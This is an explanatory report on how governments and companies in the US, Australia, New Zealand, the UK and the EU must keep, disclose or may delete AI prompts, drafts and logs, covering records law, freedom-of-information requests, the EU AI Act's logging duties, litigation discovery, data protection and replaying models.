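The rule on audit trails is awkward for investigators because it doesn't require a log to exist when an investigation starts. In one of the guidance's two scenarios, an agency logs everything its employees do on its AI platform. When the security department suspects an employee of misusing resources, it captures that person's log for an investigation, and the log becomes a federal record. Until then it probably wasn't a record, and agencies can delete non-records without a schedule.

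### The life of one draft

Suppose a US federal agency ran the housing supplement, and its caseworker received the same AI draft at 10:42 and sent the same letter at 10:51. The events of those nine minutes would determine what the agency may do with the draft.

If the caseworker rejected the draft and closed the window, the draft was probably never a record, and the agency can delete it at any time.

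If the caseworker drafted the text in ChatGPT and pasted it into the letter, it is less clear whether the original draft is the agency's record. The agency plainly relied on the text, but the National Archives advises that an agency has not necessarily "received" AI text that exists only on a supplier's platform. The agency could therefore argue that the draft was never its record.

If the letter tool saved the draft in the case file, the draft was probably a record, because the agency had it in its own system and used it to decide a claim. The agency then needs an approved schedule before destroying it, and a government-wide schedule already offers two:

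- **Transitory records** are those needed for less than 180 days and not needed to meet a legal or financial obligation. An agency can destroy them once it no longer needs them.
- **Intermediary records** are those used to create a later record. An agency can destroy them as soon as the later record exists.

The draft fits the second description. By 10:52 the agency could lawfully destroy it, unless a lawsuit or pending information request already required keeping it. The agency would keep the finished letter for as long as any other decision letter, since under the guidance "the fact that AI was used is secondary."

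An agency can choose to keep more. The guidance suggests, for instance, that staff who handle freedom of information requests might have to save the prompts they use to search for documents, in case the agency must later prove in court that it searched properly. A benefits agency could apply the same reasoning to refusals, which claimants often challenge, but it is not required to.

Some of the background material will last much longer than the draft. No government-wide records schedule yet covers agencies' AI policies or the data they gather to train AI, so an agency can't destroy either until it gets its own schedule approved. An investigator in 2029 may therefore find the agency's rules on using AI but not the prompt.

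### Australia starts from the other end

The National Archives of Australia treats all AI-generated content that agencies create or receive as Commonwealth records, subject to the Archives Act 1983. Agencies can still destroy low-value material, such as rough notes and duplicates, under a standing permission called "normal administrative practice".

Agencies should keep an AI output that contributes significantly to an important record, concerns a sensitive or high-risk matter, or supports a decision. They can usually destroy minor drafts of routine documents, unused research and anything generated only for reference. The agency should keep the AI draft of Ms Hall's refusal because it supplied the reasoning and nearly all the wording of a decision about her income.

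If an agency can destroy an AI output, it can normally destroy the prompt too. If it keeps the output, it may also need the prompt and other inputs to show how the output was produced, and this need grows with the AI's role in the decision. Whole chat logs can generally be destroyed, but agencies should first give staff enough time to copy anything important into the official records system.

The guidance warns at length against *over-retention*, which means keeping AI records after they have stopped being useful. It counts saving a whole chat session as over-retention if only some of the prompts matter. It also asks agencies to delete old logs automatically, with a way to suspend deletion for an inquiry or an access request, and to train staff to delete old prompts themselves.

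That advice gives investigators weaker evidence. A full log is good evidence partly because nobody chose what went into it. If the caseworker saves one prompt out of six, the investigator sees only the prompt chosen by someone who may later be blamed for the result.

AI tools built into business systems need more rigorous record-keeping, particularly if they make or heavily inform decisions. Agencies may have to keep individual recommendations, the source data, the logs, and records of how they tested and configured the system. AI agents act on their own, so agencies have a greater need to keep evidence of the agents' actions and the instructions behind them. The archives offers no specific rules for agents yet but promises more advice as practice develops. The American guidance lists five common uses of AI, and in each of them a user asks for a piece of text.

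### Other governments' rules

New South Wales goes further than the Australian federal government on prompts. The NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and recordkeeping* treats anything created in government business as a State record, whether a person or an AI system produced it. A record made by AI needs metadata that identifies it as AI-generated, names the software and lists the prompts, inputs or algorithms used. Offices can discard some drafts but not those that show how they reached a decision.

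The New Zealand Government suggests that an agency may need to keep an AI draft if it "influenced or contributed meaningfully to" the final version, along with the prompt if readers need it to understand how the draft was produced. Influence is the right thing to care about, but a busy adviser has to judge it at the time, and even an investigator with the whole file may be unable to do that.

Some American states define records more broadly than the federal government does. In North Carolina, according to the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*, an official "makes" a prompt and "receives" an output, so both are public records if they concern public business, even if they are stored on OpenAI's servers or in an employee's personal account. The state's Court of Appeals ruled on a similar question in 2023, after the city of Charlotte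 refused to release council members' survey answers because only its consultants had them. The court held that the city's contractual right to demand the answers was enough. On that reasoning, the draft in the ChatGPT tab would be a public record in North Carolina, even though a federal agency might not treat it as a record.

Offices don't always have to keep a draft for long, even if it is a public record. North Carolina's retention schedules let offices destroy many drafts after final approval, if the drafts are no longer needed to support the "analysis or conclusions" of the official record. But a chatbot's comparison of two job candidates might have to stay in the personnel files.

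In Washington State, King County's *Records Management Guidance Generative AI* (2026) classes both prompts and results as public records. Those used to develop policies, budgets or contracts must be kept for six years, and those used to answer a complaint from the public for three. But the county's Copilot Chat is set to delete everything after 30 days, on the assumption that most of it is transitory. An employee who needs to keep a chat must copy each prompt and answer into another document by hand before then.

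Here is how Ms Hall's draft and its prompt would probably fare under each set of rules:

| Rules | The draft | The prompt |
|---|---|---|
| US federal | Can go once the letter exists | A record only if saved in an agency system and used officially |
| Australian federal | Keep, because it supported a decision | Probably keep |
| New South Wales | Keep, if it shows how the office decided | Record in the metadata |
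| New Zealand | May need to be kept, as it shaped the letter | May need to be kept, if it explains the draft |
| North Carolina | Can go after approval, unless the letter's conclusions depend on it | Same as the draft |
| King County | Gone after 30 days as "drafting and editing", unless someone copies it | Same as the draft |

### A decision questioned three years later

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that agencies that don't record their AI interactions effectively shield their decisions from oversight. Marcum (2026) objects to the policy that federal employees' prompts count as records only if agencies maintain them on their own systems, and says the public seems to have had no chance to comment on it. The case for keeping fewer records comes mostly from the National Archives of Australia, which warns that keeping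 too many raises costs, makes authoritative records harder to find, leaves sensitive information exposed for longer and slows access requests.

Suppose Ms Hall finds a lawyer in April 2029, and the agency destroyed the draft and the prompt on the day it sent the letter. She can still win, because the letter states the £1,740 figure, the payslips are on file with the bonus marked, and anyone can redo the sum. This decision can be reviewed without the AI material because the letter gave the real reasons for it and they could be checked.

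Losing the logs matters more to an auditor who wants to know whether the same thing happened to other people. The auditor could have searched them for every refusal that the same model version drafted from a payslip with a bonus. Without them, the auditor would have to recalculate every refusal, and still couldn't tell whether the tool, its instructions or the staff caused the errors.

Records of prompts and answers matter most when the final document doesn't show the reasons for a decision. In the humanities grants case, only a spreadsheet of them revealed how officials had picked some of the projects. The UNC School of Government recounts that a city employee in Washington State, preparing to buy billing software, asked ChatGPT to write requirements that would exclude one supplier "without explicitly saying so", and then requirements that would favour another. Some of ChatGPT's language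 went into the published request for proposals, but readers could not have seen the intention behind it. The favoured supplier won a five-year contract worth $2.7 million.

Under the US federal rules, a prompt like that would probably not be a record if the employee had typed it into an outside chatbot and never saved it. King County's schedule might require keeping it for six years, if it counted as part of developing a contract, or not at all, if it counted as "drafting and editing". Ramzanali and Mullins are right about this kind of case, because under either set of rules, whether the prompt was kept would depend on the employee, who had good reason not to file it.

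Security is a much better reason to delete logs than storage cost. Keeping six years of full logs for the organisation with 10,000 staff would cost only about $2,400 a year. But a chat log can mix claimants' medical details with staff gossip and fraud controls, and a single break-in could expose all of it.

Reviewing AI sessions before release also delays access requests. An official who used AI as often as Kingsland's city manager would have about 672 sessions a year, and answering a request for all of them would take 56 hours at five minutes each. But a request about one claim would take minutes if the office had filed the prompt and the draft with the case.

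A better rule would depend on what the AI was used for. Offices could delete most chats after a few months, but keep the prompt, the sources and the draft behind any decision about a person, a grant or a contract for as long as someone can challenge it. California already has a similar rule for the first drafts of AI-written police reports. The filing should be automatic, because nobody can tell at the time which refusal will end up in court, and a caseworker who made a mistake is especially unlikely to notice that the draft is important.

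### Asking to see the prompts

A prompt that an agency keeps is not necessarily public. In the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026), media lawyer Steve Zansberg describes the usual two-step test for access. The requested material must count as a record, and if it does, the government must prove that an exemption applies in order to withhold it. When the article appeared in September 2026, no US court had published a decision on how either step works for chatbot conversations, so agencies had been deciding for themselves. The Texas Department of Transportation released numerous ChatGPT conversations, while the city of Colorado Springs refused to release its mayor's, calling them deliberative material and work product prepared for an elected official.

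The largest early release of ChatGPT logs came from Washington State. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) describes requests to nearly a dozen cities for two years of logs, which produced thousands of pages. Bellingham and Everett answered fastest and most fully, and Seattle was still replying in instalments. The cities redacted some chats, including ones with details of an active police investigation or computer code for tracking homeless encampments.

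Reporters could match the logs to finished documents. About half the sentences in a letter from Bellingham's mayor supporting a tribe's grant application fully or partly matched ChatGPT's text. Everett's mayor urged a congressman to back a bill on police drones in a letter written entirely by ChatGPT from a three-sentence prompt. Everett had told staff in July 2024 to label AI material released for public policy decisions, but none of the records that the reporters reviewed carried any such disclosure, so the records request, rather than labels, revealed the AI use in these documents.

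Logs can also help officials by providing better evidence of human review than a signature does. In one exchange, an Everett employee objected to ChatGPT's statement that public comments on the city's plan showed concern about rapid development, saying that the 29 comments seemed supportive of more housing.

In the UK, the Freedom of Information Act covers information that a public authority holds, so a requester doesn't have to show that an AI chat is formally a record. In 2025 a journalist used the Act to get the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. *Why a journalist could obtain a minister’s ChatGPT prompts* reports that Kyle had asked for a draft speech, explanations of policy and suggestions of podcasts to appear on, and attributes the release to the use of a government device. Official information in a private account can also fall under the Act. Departments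 can withhold information about policy still being developed if the public interest favours secrecy. Requesters can't use the Act to get a chat that the department deleted before anyone asked for it.

### Are prompts deliberations?

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has made the boldest claim to secrecy. A team from DOGE, the cost-cutting office behind the humanities cancellations, used AI at HUD to pick out housing regulations to change or abolish. Democracy Forward, a legal non-profit, requested the records under the federal Freedom of Information Act. It received a presentation on the tool, which according to FedScoop treated eliminating a regulation as "the default case". HUD withheld more than 100 other documents. Harper, who works on government secrecy at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, reports that HUD claimed prompts and "deliberative AI input" as privileged.

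The deliberative process privilege lets agencies withhold internal discussion that comes before a decision, so that officials can speak frankly without fear of publicity. Harper objects that HUD extended the privilege to chatbots with no apparent precedent or Justice Department guidance, and that if it covers prompts, agencies could hide almost any policy that involved AI.

HUD's position is more reasonable for prompts than for outputs. An official who tries six versions of a question is still working out what to ask, and might ask less freely if a reporter could read all six. Nobody expects officials to publish their web searches either. But publishing a chatbot's answer won't make its later answers less candid, as publishing a colleague's advice might. Federal law also requires an agency to foresee actual harm from disclosure before it withholds anything on this ground, and courts have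 refused to protect documents that an agency has expressly adopted as its policy. If HUD deleted a rule for the reason the tool gave, the public has a strong claim to see that reason.

Courts may settle the question soon. In *Democracy Forward v. OPM* (2026), the non-profit Democracy Forward sued HUD and three other agencies, and the government denied its allegations in its answer. The Department of Veterans Affairs has been more open, giving Democracy Forward records that confirm the department used AI to repeal guidance documents. In September 2026 the Democracy Defenders Fund announced a suit on behalf of The War Horse, a news organisation, over the Defense Department's refusal to disclose how senior military officials use generative AI.

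### The president's chatbot

A separate law, the Presidential Records Act, covers material that the president, and the staff who advise or assist the president, create or receive in the course of official duties. Unlike the Federal Records Act's definition of a record, its definition doesn't depend on whether anyone preserved the material or should have. A prompt that wouldn't count as a record in a federal department could therefore count as one in the White House.

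On 28 October 2026, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on two House committees, relied on that definition in a letter to President Trump. They wrote that the prompts Trump and White House staff submit to chatbots in their official work, and the answers, belong to the United States and must be preserved (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026). The letter followed reports that Trump had spent hours in the Oval Office in December 2025 talking to Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. Trump reportedly asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok replied that many would probably celebrate. A few weeks later, Trump ordered the operation that captured Maduro.

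The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) reports that there is no evidence Grok determined the decision, and that the two Democrats wanted a briefing by 11 November. An administration official replied that the White House preserves all the records the law requires, according to *TIME* reporting cited in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

That reply is less reassuring than it sounds, because the administration disputes what the law requires. On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion declaring the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional, and the White House issued a memo on records the next day. Schiff (2026) and other senators wrote that they feared important records would be unlawfully destroyed. Historians and transparency groups sued. On 20 May Judge John Bates found the Act "likely constitutional" and ordered most White House staff to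 comply, but the order does not directly bind Trump or Vice President Vance, according to The Standing's *DOJ opinion declares Presidential Records Act unconstitutional* (2026). DRG News (2026) reports that the order also forbids staff to create records in text or disappearing-message accounts without copying them to an official account.

The government appealed. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reports that in October the appeals judges pressed the government's lawyer to name a limit on a president's power over official papers. Former archives officials had told the court that complying with the Act places a minimal burden on the executive branch (*Brief of Amici Curiae by Former National Archives and Records Administration Officials*, 2026).

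Whether a transcript of the Grok conversation survives may depend on whose device and account were used. The White House's technology director told the court that its systems prevent staff from deleting electronic documents, emails, chats and texts created on official devices, according to The Washington Times (2026). If Trump talked to Grok through Musk's phone, those systems wouldn't have captured the conversation, and only Grok's developer would have a copy. Even if the transcript was preserved as a presidential record, the public couldn't request it until January 2034, because such records are closed to public requests for five years after a president leaves office. Congress and the courts can get them sooner.

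### Does disclosure push officials to unrecorded tools?

Officials who expect their prompts to be made public have a reason to use a chatbot that doesn't keep them. If many did so, broad access rights would leave investigators with less evidence. This worry predates AI. The *Brief of Amici Curiae by Members of Congress* (2026) argues that Congress took care to limit any chilling effect on advice to presidents when it wrote the Presidential Records Act.

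The evidence on chatbots so far is a handful of anecdotes, and not all of them support the worry. The Washington requests returned no chats from any elected official in Bellingham or Everett. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, told Sanford she had used ChatGPT and Claude for work but hadn't been logged in, so nothing was saved. She regarded the use as transitory and gave no sign that she had been avoiding disclosure. She also said she now makes sure to log in, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if the worry were right. Several employees' logs end with the question "How do I export my ChatGPT history?", probably because the city had told them about the request and they were trying to comply.

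Staff who had switched to private chatbots to avoid records requests wouldn't appear in these logs, so the anecdotes can't show how many did. A city could look for this shift by comparing its logs before and after a well-publicised release of records. If recorded sessions fell sharply but a detector's estimate of the share of AI-written letters stayed the same, staff had probably switched to tools the city couldn't see.

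Until someone does this, fear of evasion is a poor reason to keep prompts secret. Offices can reduce the temptation by providing an approved tool as good as the private ones, and by requiring work accounts, as the UNC School of Government recommends. Offices also lose a great deal of material without any evasion. If a reporter asks King County for a Copilot chat six weeks after an employee typed it, the county will have nothing to disclose unless the employee saved a copy.

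## Company records: logging duties and litigation discovery

Companies have no equivalent of the public records laws. Tax and company law make them keep accounts, but nothing general obliges a firm to archive its reasons for refusing a loan or choosing one job candidate over another, and a reporter can't use freedom of information law to ask. A company's AI records survive if a specific rule covers them or a lawsuit stops their deletion. (Some also survive because nobody got round to deleting them.)

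### What the EU AI Act requires a system to record

The EU's AI Act has the broadest specific rule on logging. Besides requiring AI output to be marked, it requires *high-risk* systems to keep automatic logs. The high-risk categories cover AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices (Annex I), and AI for sensitive uses (Annex III), including screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and assessing claims for public benefits. A chatbot that helps a manager write memos normally falls into neither category.

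*Article 12*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications. They must also help the *provider* (the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name) and the *deployer* (the organisation that uses it) monitor how the system works.

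These purposes concern the safety of the system as a whole rather than giving one person an explanation. Only remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, has a minimum list of required fields. Its logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

Article 12 has no such list for hiring tools. A provider could log errors, model updates and unusual inputs, and argue that it doesn't need to record any applicant's score. A regulator might well reject that argument, since an employer can hardly monitor a scoring tool without its scores, but the article's text doesn't settle the question.

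### Six months, if the logs are under your control

*Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, from Mishcon de Reya, sets out the duty of providers to keep logs, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duty of deployers in nearly the same words. Both must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

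Public authorities count as deployers. If Ms Hall had claimed her housing supplement in an EU country, and the office had used a high-risk tool to assess her income, the office would have to keep the tool's logs for the same six months as a bank, in addition to meeting any requirements of its national archives.

Article 18 of the Act makes providers keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, while the minimum period for keeping logs is six months. An investigator who arrives in year five could therefore find a detailed description of how the tool was built but no record of what it did to anyone.

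The phrase "under their control" matters because many employers rent hiring software over the internet, so the provider has the logs and the employer may have none. The provider may have built its tool on another company's model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, requires the provider and that company to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A careful provider would include the model's logs in that agreement.

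According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover the AI systems in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act can help a job applicant find out that a log exists, because it requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists in a decision about them. Equality bodies can go through the authority that supervises AI products to obtain documentation that organisations keep under the Act. Articles 12, 19 and 26 give the applicant no right to see the log, but European data protection law lets people ask for their own data, which should include any score.

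### Later dates and an unfinished standard

None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems, but the July amendments postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late:

| System | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
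| Other older systems | Only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date above |

The last row is a large exception. A private employer could go on using a hiring tool that reached the market in November 2027 without ever having to keep its logs, as long as the tool's design didn't change significantly. Suppliers withdraw old language models every year or two, so there will probably be frequent disputes over whether replacing the model inside a tool counts as a significant change in design.

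A provider that follows a *harmonised standard* is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The first such standard for the Act came out in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026) and took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers quality management, not logging.

Two draft standards cover logging. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical content, and the European draft, prEN 18229-1, ties it to the Act. By June 2026, the international draft had reached its final vote stage and the European draft had gone out for comment. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) gives a publication date of 14 June 2027. If that date holds, providers will have less than six months to apply the standard before the first deadline.

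The 2025 version of the international draft would give an investigator more information than Article 12 does. It lists users' requests and their outcomes, software errors, and human interventions among the events that should trigger a log entry. According to its introduction, developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running. The draft is weaker on retention. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, reports that firms should store logs long term only if a law or regulator requires it.

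CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the European draft, has its own clauses on retention, log protection and privacy, but these may still change. In the meantime, providers can use a non-binding record-keeping guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

### An AI-drafted email to an investor

US stockbrokers already have to keep much more. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a brokerage firm to keep the business communications it receives and sends, including internal memos and any approvals, for at least three years, and to keep them easily accessible for the first two. A separate SEC rule requires investment advisers to keep written advice and recommendations for five years from the end of the financial year.

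Suppose that on 4 May 2026 a broker asks an AI assistant to draft an email to a client about a bond fund. In the draft, the assistant writes that the client can withdraw money at any time without charge, but the fund takes 2% of anything withdrawn in the first five years. The broker sends the email unchanged.

The firm has to keep that email until at least 4 May 2029. It is less certain whether the firm must also keep the prompt and the draft, because the rule doesn't mention AI and neither document went to the client. The firm could argue that an exchange with software is not a communication. It would have little basis for that argument if its chatbot had answered the client directly, because the client's question would be a communication received and the chatbot's answer would be a communication sent.

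FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, has told firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. In its 2026 oversight report, it suggests that firms store prompts and outputs and track which model version they used. This good-practice advice doesn't make every prompt a record that a firm must keep for three years.

Three years is also shorter than the time the client has to complain, which is generally up to six years after the event for FINRA arbitration. A client who first withdraws money in 2030 and loses 2% would be in time, but the firm could lawfully have destroyed the email the year before. The client may still have a copy, which proves that the false statement was made but not whether the broker or the software made it up. The source of the error matters less to the client, who can claim against the firm either way, than to the broker or to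 a regulator who wants to know how many other clients received the same sentence.

The SEC deals with two problems that the AI Act largely leaves to standards and national regulators. Brokerage firms must store electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or with a complete trail of changes and deletions. The SEC also punishes firms whose staff do business where the firm can't see it, and since 2021 it has collected more than $2 billion in penalties over messages on personal phones and apps such as WhatsApp. A chatbot on a broker's own phone raises the same problem, at least if the exchange counts as a communication.

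### A rejected applicant

Since 1 October 2025, California's employment discrimination rules have required employers to keep "automated-decision system data" for four years from the creation of the record or the employment decision, whichever is later. The term covers the system's inputs and outputs, and data used to customise the system for a particular employer. The rules apply both to software that makes employment decisions and to software that helps a person make them.

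In a hypothetical case, a 54-year-old woman applies for a job as a purchasing manager. A tool gives each of the 300 applications a score out of 100, and hers gets 61. The recruiter reads the 20 with the highest scores, all 68 or above, and the company rejects everyone else on 3 March 2028. She suspects that the tool lowered her score because of her age. A recruiter in Los Angeles would need to keep records including her application, her score, the ranking and probably the model's scoring instructions.

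Her chances of ever seeing those records depend heavily on where she applied:

| Where she applied | Minimum period for the employer's records | Time she has to act |
|---|---|---|
| France, under the AI Act | Six months, to September 2028 | Five years from when the discrimination comes to light, so March 2033 at the earliest |
| US, under federal law | One year, to March 2029 | 180 or 300 days to file a charge, depending on the state |
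| California | Four years, to March 2032 | Three years to complain to the state's Civil Rights Department, then a year to sue once it gives permission |

The two American retention periods fit their deadlines. An employer that learns of a charge or complaint must also keep the relevant records until the case is over, so the records should survive a slow investigation. But the federal rule, which predates AI, covers records that the employer made or kept, and an employer might argue that it neither made nor kept a score stored on a supplier's server.

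In France there is a gap of at least four and a half years. The company could delete the scores in September 2028 and still comply with Article 26, unless "appropriate to the intended purpose" requires keeping them longer. For a hiring tool it arguably should, since logs are kept partly to find out whether the tool discriminates, and people have five years to bring a discrimination claim. The table assumes that the AI Act covers the tool. The Act sets no minimum retention period for an older system that nobody has redesigned.

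Large cases come even later. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes recruitment software, in February 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him. In May 2025 a federal court in California allowed an age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over who had used the platform since September 2020. By then the oldest of those applications were more than four and a half years old. Workday had known about the suit since 2023, but the employers that used its software were not defendants, and many may have had no reason to stop routinely deleting records.

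### Discovery and the duty to preserve

*Discovery* is the stage of a US lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant information that the other asks for, within reason and subject to privilege. It reaches much further than any of the rules above because it covers any relevant record that exists, such as a recruiter's chat with an AI tool, even if no regulation required anyone to keep it. The ChatGPT spreadsheet in the humanities grants lawsuit also came out through a court order.

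A company must stop deleting relevant material once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, which may be well before anyone files one. In the example, the rejected applicant might email the company in April 2028 saying she believes the software marked her down for her age and that she is taking legal advice. A US employer would then have to suspend automatic deletion of her application and the related logs. It should also tell its software supplier, which might otherwise keep deleting them on schedule.

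The penalties for losing electronic evidence depend on the company's intent. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act if a company failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the evidence and it cannot be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures to cure the harm. The court can tell the jury to presume that the lost logs were unfavourable to the company, or decide the case against it, only if the company intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

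So a company that deletes all its chats after 30 days and first hears from the applicant ten months later has usually done nothing wrong. This gives firms a reason to choose short deletion periods for any records that no rule covers, and claimants a reason to complain in writing early, even if they aren't ready to sue.

Most European countries have nothing as broad as American discovery. A French job applicant can ask a judge to order evidence preserved or produced before any lawsuit begins, but this is of little use if the logs have already been deleted. But in 2012, in a case brought by Galina Meister, a rejected job applicant, the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer's refusal to give any information can count towards a presumption of discrimination. A court might draw a similar conclusion about an employer that deleted its scores as soon as it could, although deleting on a fixed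 schedule is easier to defend than refusing to answer.

### Which prompts are privileged

Two US protections can keep a prompt out of discovery. *Attorney-client privilege* covers confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice. The *work product* doctrine covers material prepared for a lawsuit. Work product that reveals a lawyer's opinions gets almost complete protection, but an opponent can obtain factual work product by showing a substantial need for it.

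Inside Class Actions, a blog by the law firm Covington, describes three rulings that mark out the ground:

- ***Tremblay v. OpenAI*** (August 2024): authors suing OpenAI had lawyers who tested ChatGPT with prompts of their own. The court treated those prompts as opinion work product because they reflected the lawyers' thinking about how to question the model.
- ***Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*** (May 2025): another court in northern California took the same view of lawyers' prompts and the answers to them.
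- ***United States v. Heppner*** (February 2026): a criminal defendant in New York used an AI tool on his own initiative and later sent the results to his lawyers. Judge Rakoff held that neither protection applied. The defendant had not acted on his lawyers' instructions, and the tool's terms stated that what he typed was not confidential.

A Michigan court ruled the other way on work product the same month. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman suing without a lawyer had used ChatGPT to prepare her case, and the court refused to make her hand over the material. It reasoned that a chatbot is a tool, and that typing into one is not the same as disclosing something to an opponent. The two decisions can be reconciled, because someone without a lawyer is preparing their own case, whereas Heppner had lawyers and acted without their direction. The courts still disagree about what a chatbot is, since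 Judge Rakoff treated it as a third party, at least for the purpose of confidentiality.

This gives ordinary business prompts little protection. If the recruiter had typed "give me a reason to turn this one down", the applicant's lawyer could probably get the prompt, because it would have had nothing to do with a lawsuit or legal advice. If the company's lawyer had later asked the same tool how strong the applicant's claim was, that prompt would probably be protected. Covington advises companies to assume that prompts by non-legal staff may be discoverable. It adds that Heppner might have done better with a business account that kept his inputs confidential.

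The protections therefore work fairly well for someone investigating AI influence, because what people typed when they made the decision mostly remains open to discovery. The protections cover what people typed after the dispute began.

### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The largest known preservation order for AI records came from the copyright litigation that *The New York Times* and others brought against OpenAI. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and feared that users were deleting the evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and store separately all output logs that it would otherwise delete. These included chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days.

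The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or business customers whose contracts had OpenAI store none of their data. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to users who had no part in the case, but the district judge upheld the order in June. OpenAI kept the data in a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open. The two sides later agreed to end the general duty to keep data, effective 26 September 2025, although OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved.

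The parties also disagreed about which chats the publishers could see. In November, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats after removing details that identified users. OpenAI replied that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, and proposed to search the sample and produce only the relevant ones. The district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The publishers needed the irrelevant chats too, to calculate what share of all chats contained copying.

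If Kingsland's city manager deleted a chat from his free ChatGPT account in the summer of 2025, OpenAI might still have had it long afterwards because of the order. A reporter couldn't have obtained it, since OpenAI held the data for the copyright case alone. Still, the order shows investigators of official work that a chat marked "deleted" on a user's screen is weak evidence that no copy exists.

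### The data-protection objection

OpenAI's users had a fair complaint when a court made the company keep their conversations because of a dispute over newspaper articles. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. The same objection applies to hiring logs, since the 300 applications in the example might mention a cancer treatment, a prison sentence or a child with a disability.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act are explicitly subject to data protection law, so a company can't answer a GDPR complaint just by pointing out that the data was in an AI log.

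But the GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where data is necessary to bring or defend a legal claim. The chance that a company might need its chats one day is a poor justification for keeping all of them forever. Keeping hiring scores until the deadline for discrimination claims, and then deleting them, is much easier to justify because the purpose and end date are clear.

The harder problem is that the applicant's case depends on other people's data. Her score of 61 proves very little alone. To show that the tool penalised age, her lawyer would need the scores of younger applicants with similar experience, and those people may have asked the company to delete all their data. If the company complies, her claim can become unprovable even though her own file is complete.

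Companies can reduce the conflict by storing the data differently at different stages:

1. **For the first six months**, the full log stays where the people who monitor the tool can use it.
2. **After that**, the company moves it to sealed storage. Recruiters can't search it, and opening it takes a complaint, a court order or an audit, with approval from both the legal department and the data protection officer. The system logs each opening.
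3. **At the same time**, the company deletes what no claim is likely to need, such as home addresses, and replaces names with codes. For each applicant it keeps the score, age band, relevant experience, result, model version and scoring instructions.
4. **When the deadline for claims passes**, it deletes the rest, except for any case already under way.

The GDPR similarly lets someone who needs data for a legal claim ask an organisation to *restrict* it, which means storing it without using it for anything else, even after the organisation no longer needs it. The coded table is still personal data, since 300 applicants to one company are easy to identify, but a thief would learn far less from it than from 300 CVs. Keeping only a hash of the deleted text is less helpful, because a hash can't be used to check whether older applicants scored lower.

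Sensitive data used to correct bias may have to be deleted sooner. The 2026 amendments let deployers use such data, including ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias in exceptional cases. The existing safeguards still apply, and they require deletion once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. If a company found that its tool was marking down disabled applicants and fixed it, the company would have to delete the sensitive data it had used to find the problem. Applicants the tool had already rejected would have to rely on the company's report of its findings, so the report should include the size of the effect, the dates and the model versions involved.

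## Re-running the model years later

If the scoring model still exists, the job applicant with a score of 61 has another way to look for age discrimination. Her lawyer could resubmit her application, changing only the dates that reveal her age, and see whether the score rises. This is a form of *replay*, which means running a logged input through the same model again.

The simplest use of replay is to check whether a logged output is plausible. If the manager in the housing case says the model would never count a bonus as income, but it does so in 92 of 100 replays, the manager is wrong about the model. An investigator can also change the prompt, for instance by repeating the rule on one-off payments, to see whether the answer changes. Changing a name or an age can show whether the model treats groups differently. These tests don't show what a caseworker or recruiter would have done with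 a different answer.

### What has to be the same

| What a replay needs | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The same weights, which are the numbers a model learned in training | A newer model may get the sum right and hide the fault |
| The system prompt and the full prompt | The input may lack the rule on one-off payments |
| The retrieved documents, in the versions the model received | The model may read a corrected payslip |
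| The settings | Answers may vary more or less than they did |
| The tools, or a record of what they returned | A search or lookup may return something new |
| The serving software and hardware | Small differences in arithmetic may change the text |

Software engineers often use a package called a container to save a program along with everything it needs to run. Alnasir warns that this isn't enough for AI, because a container image doesn't identify the weights, the settings or the hardware.

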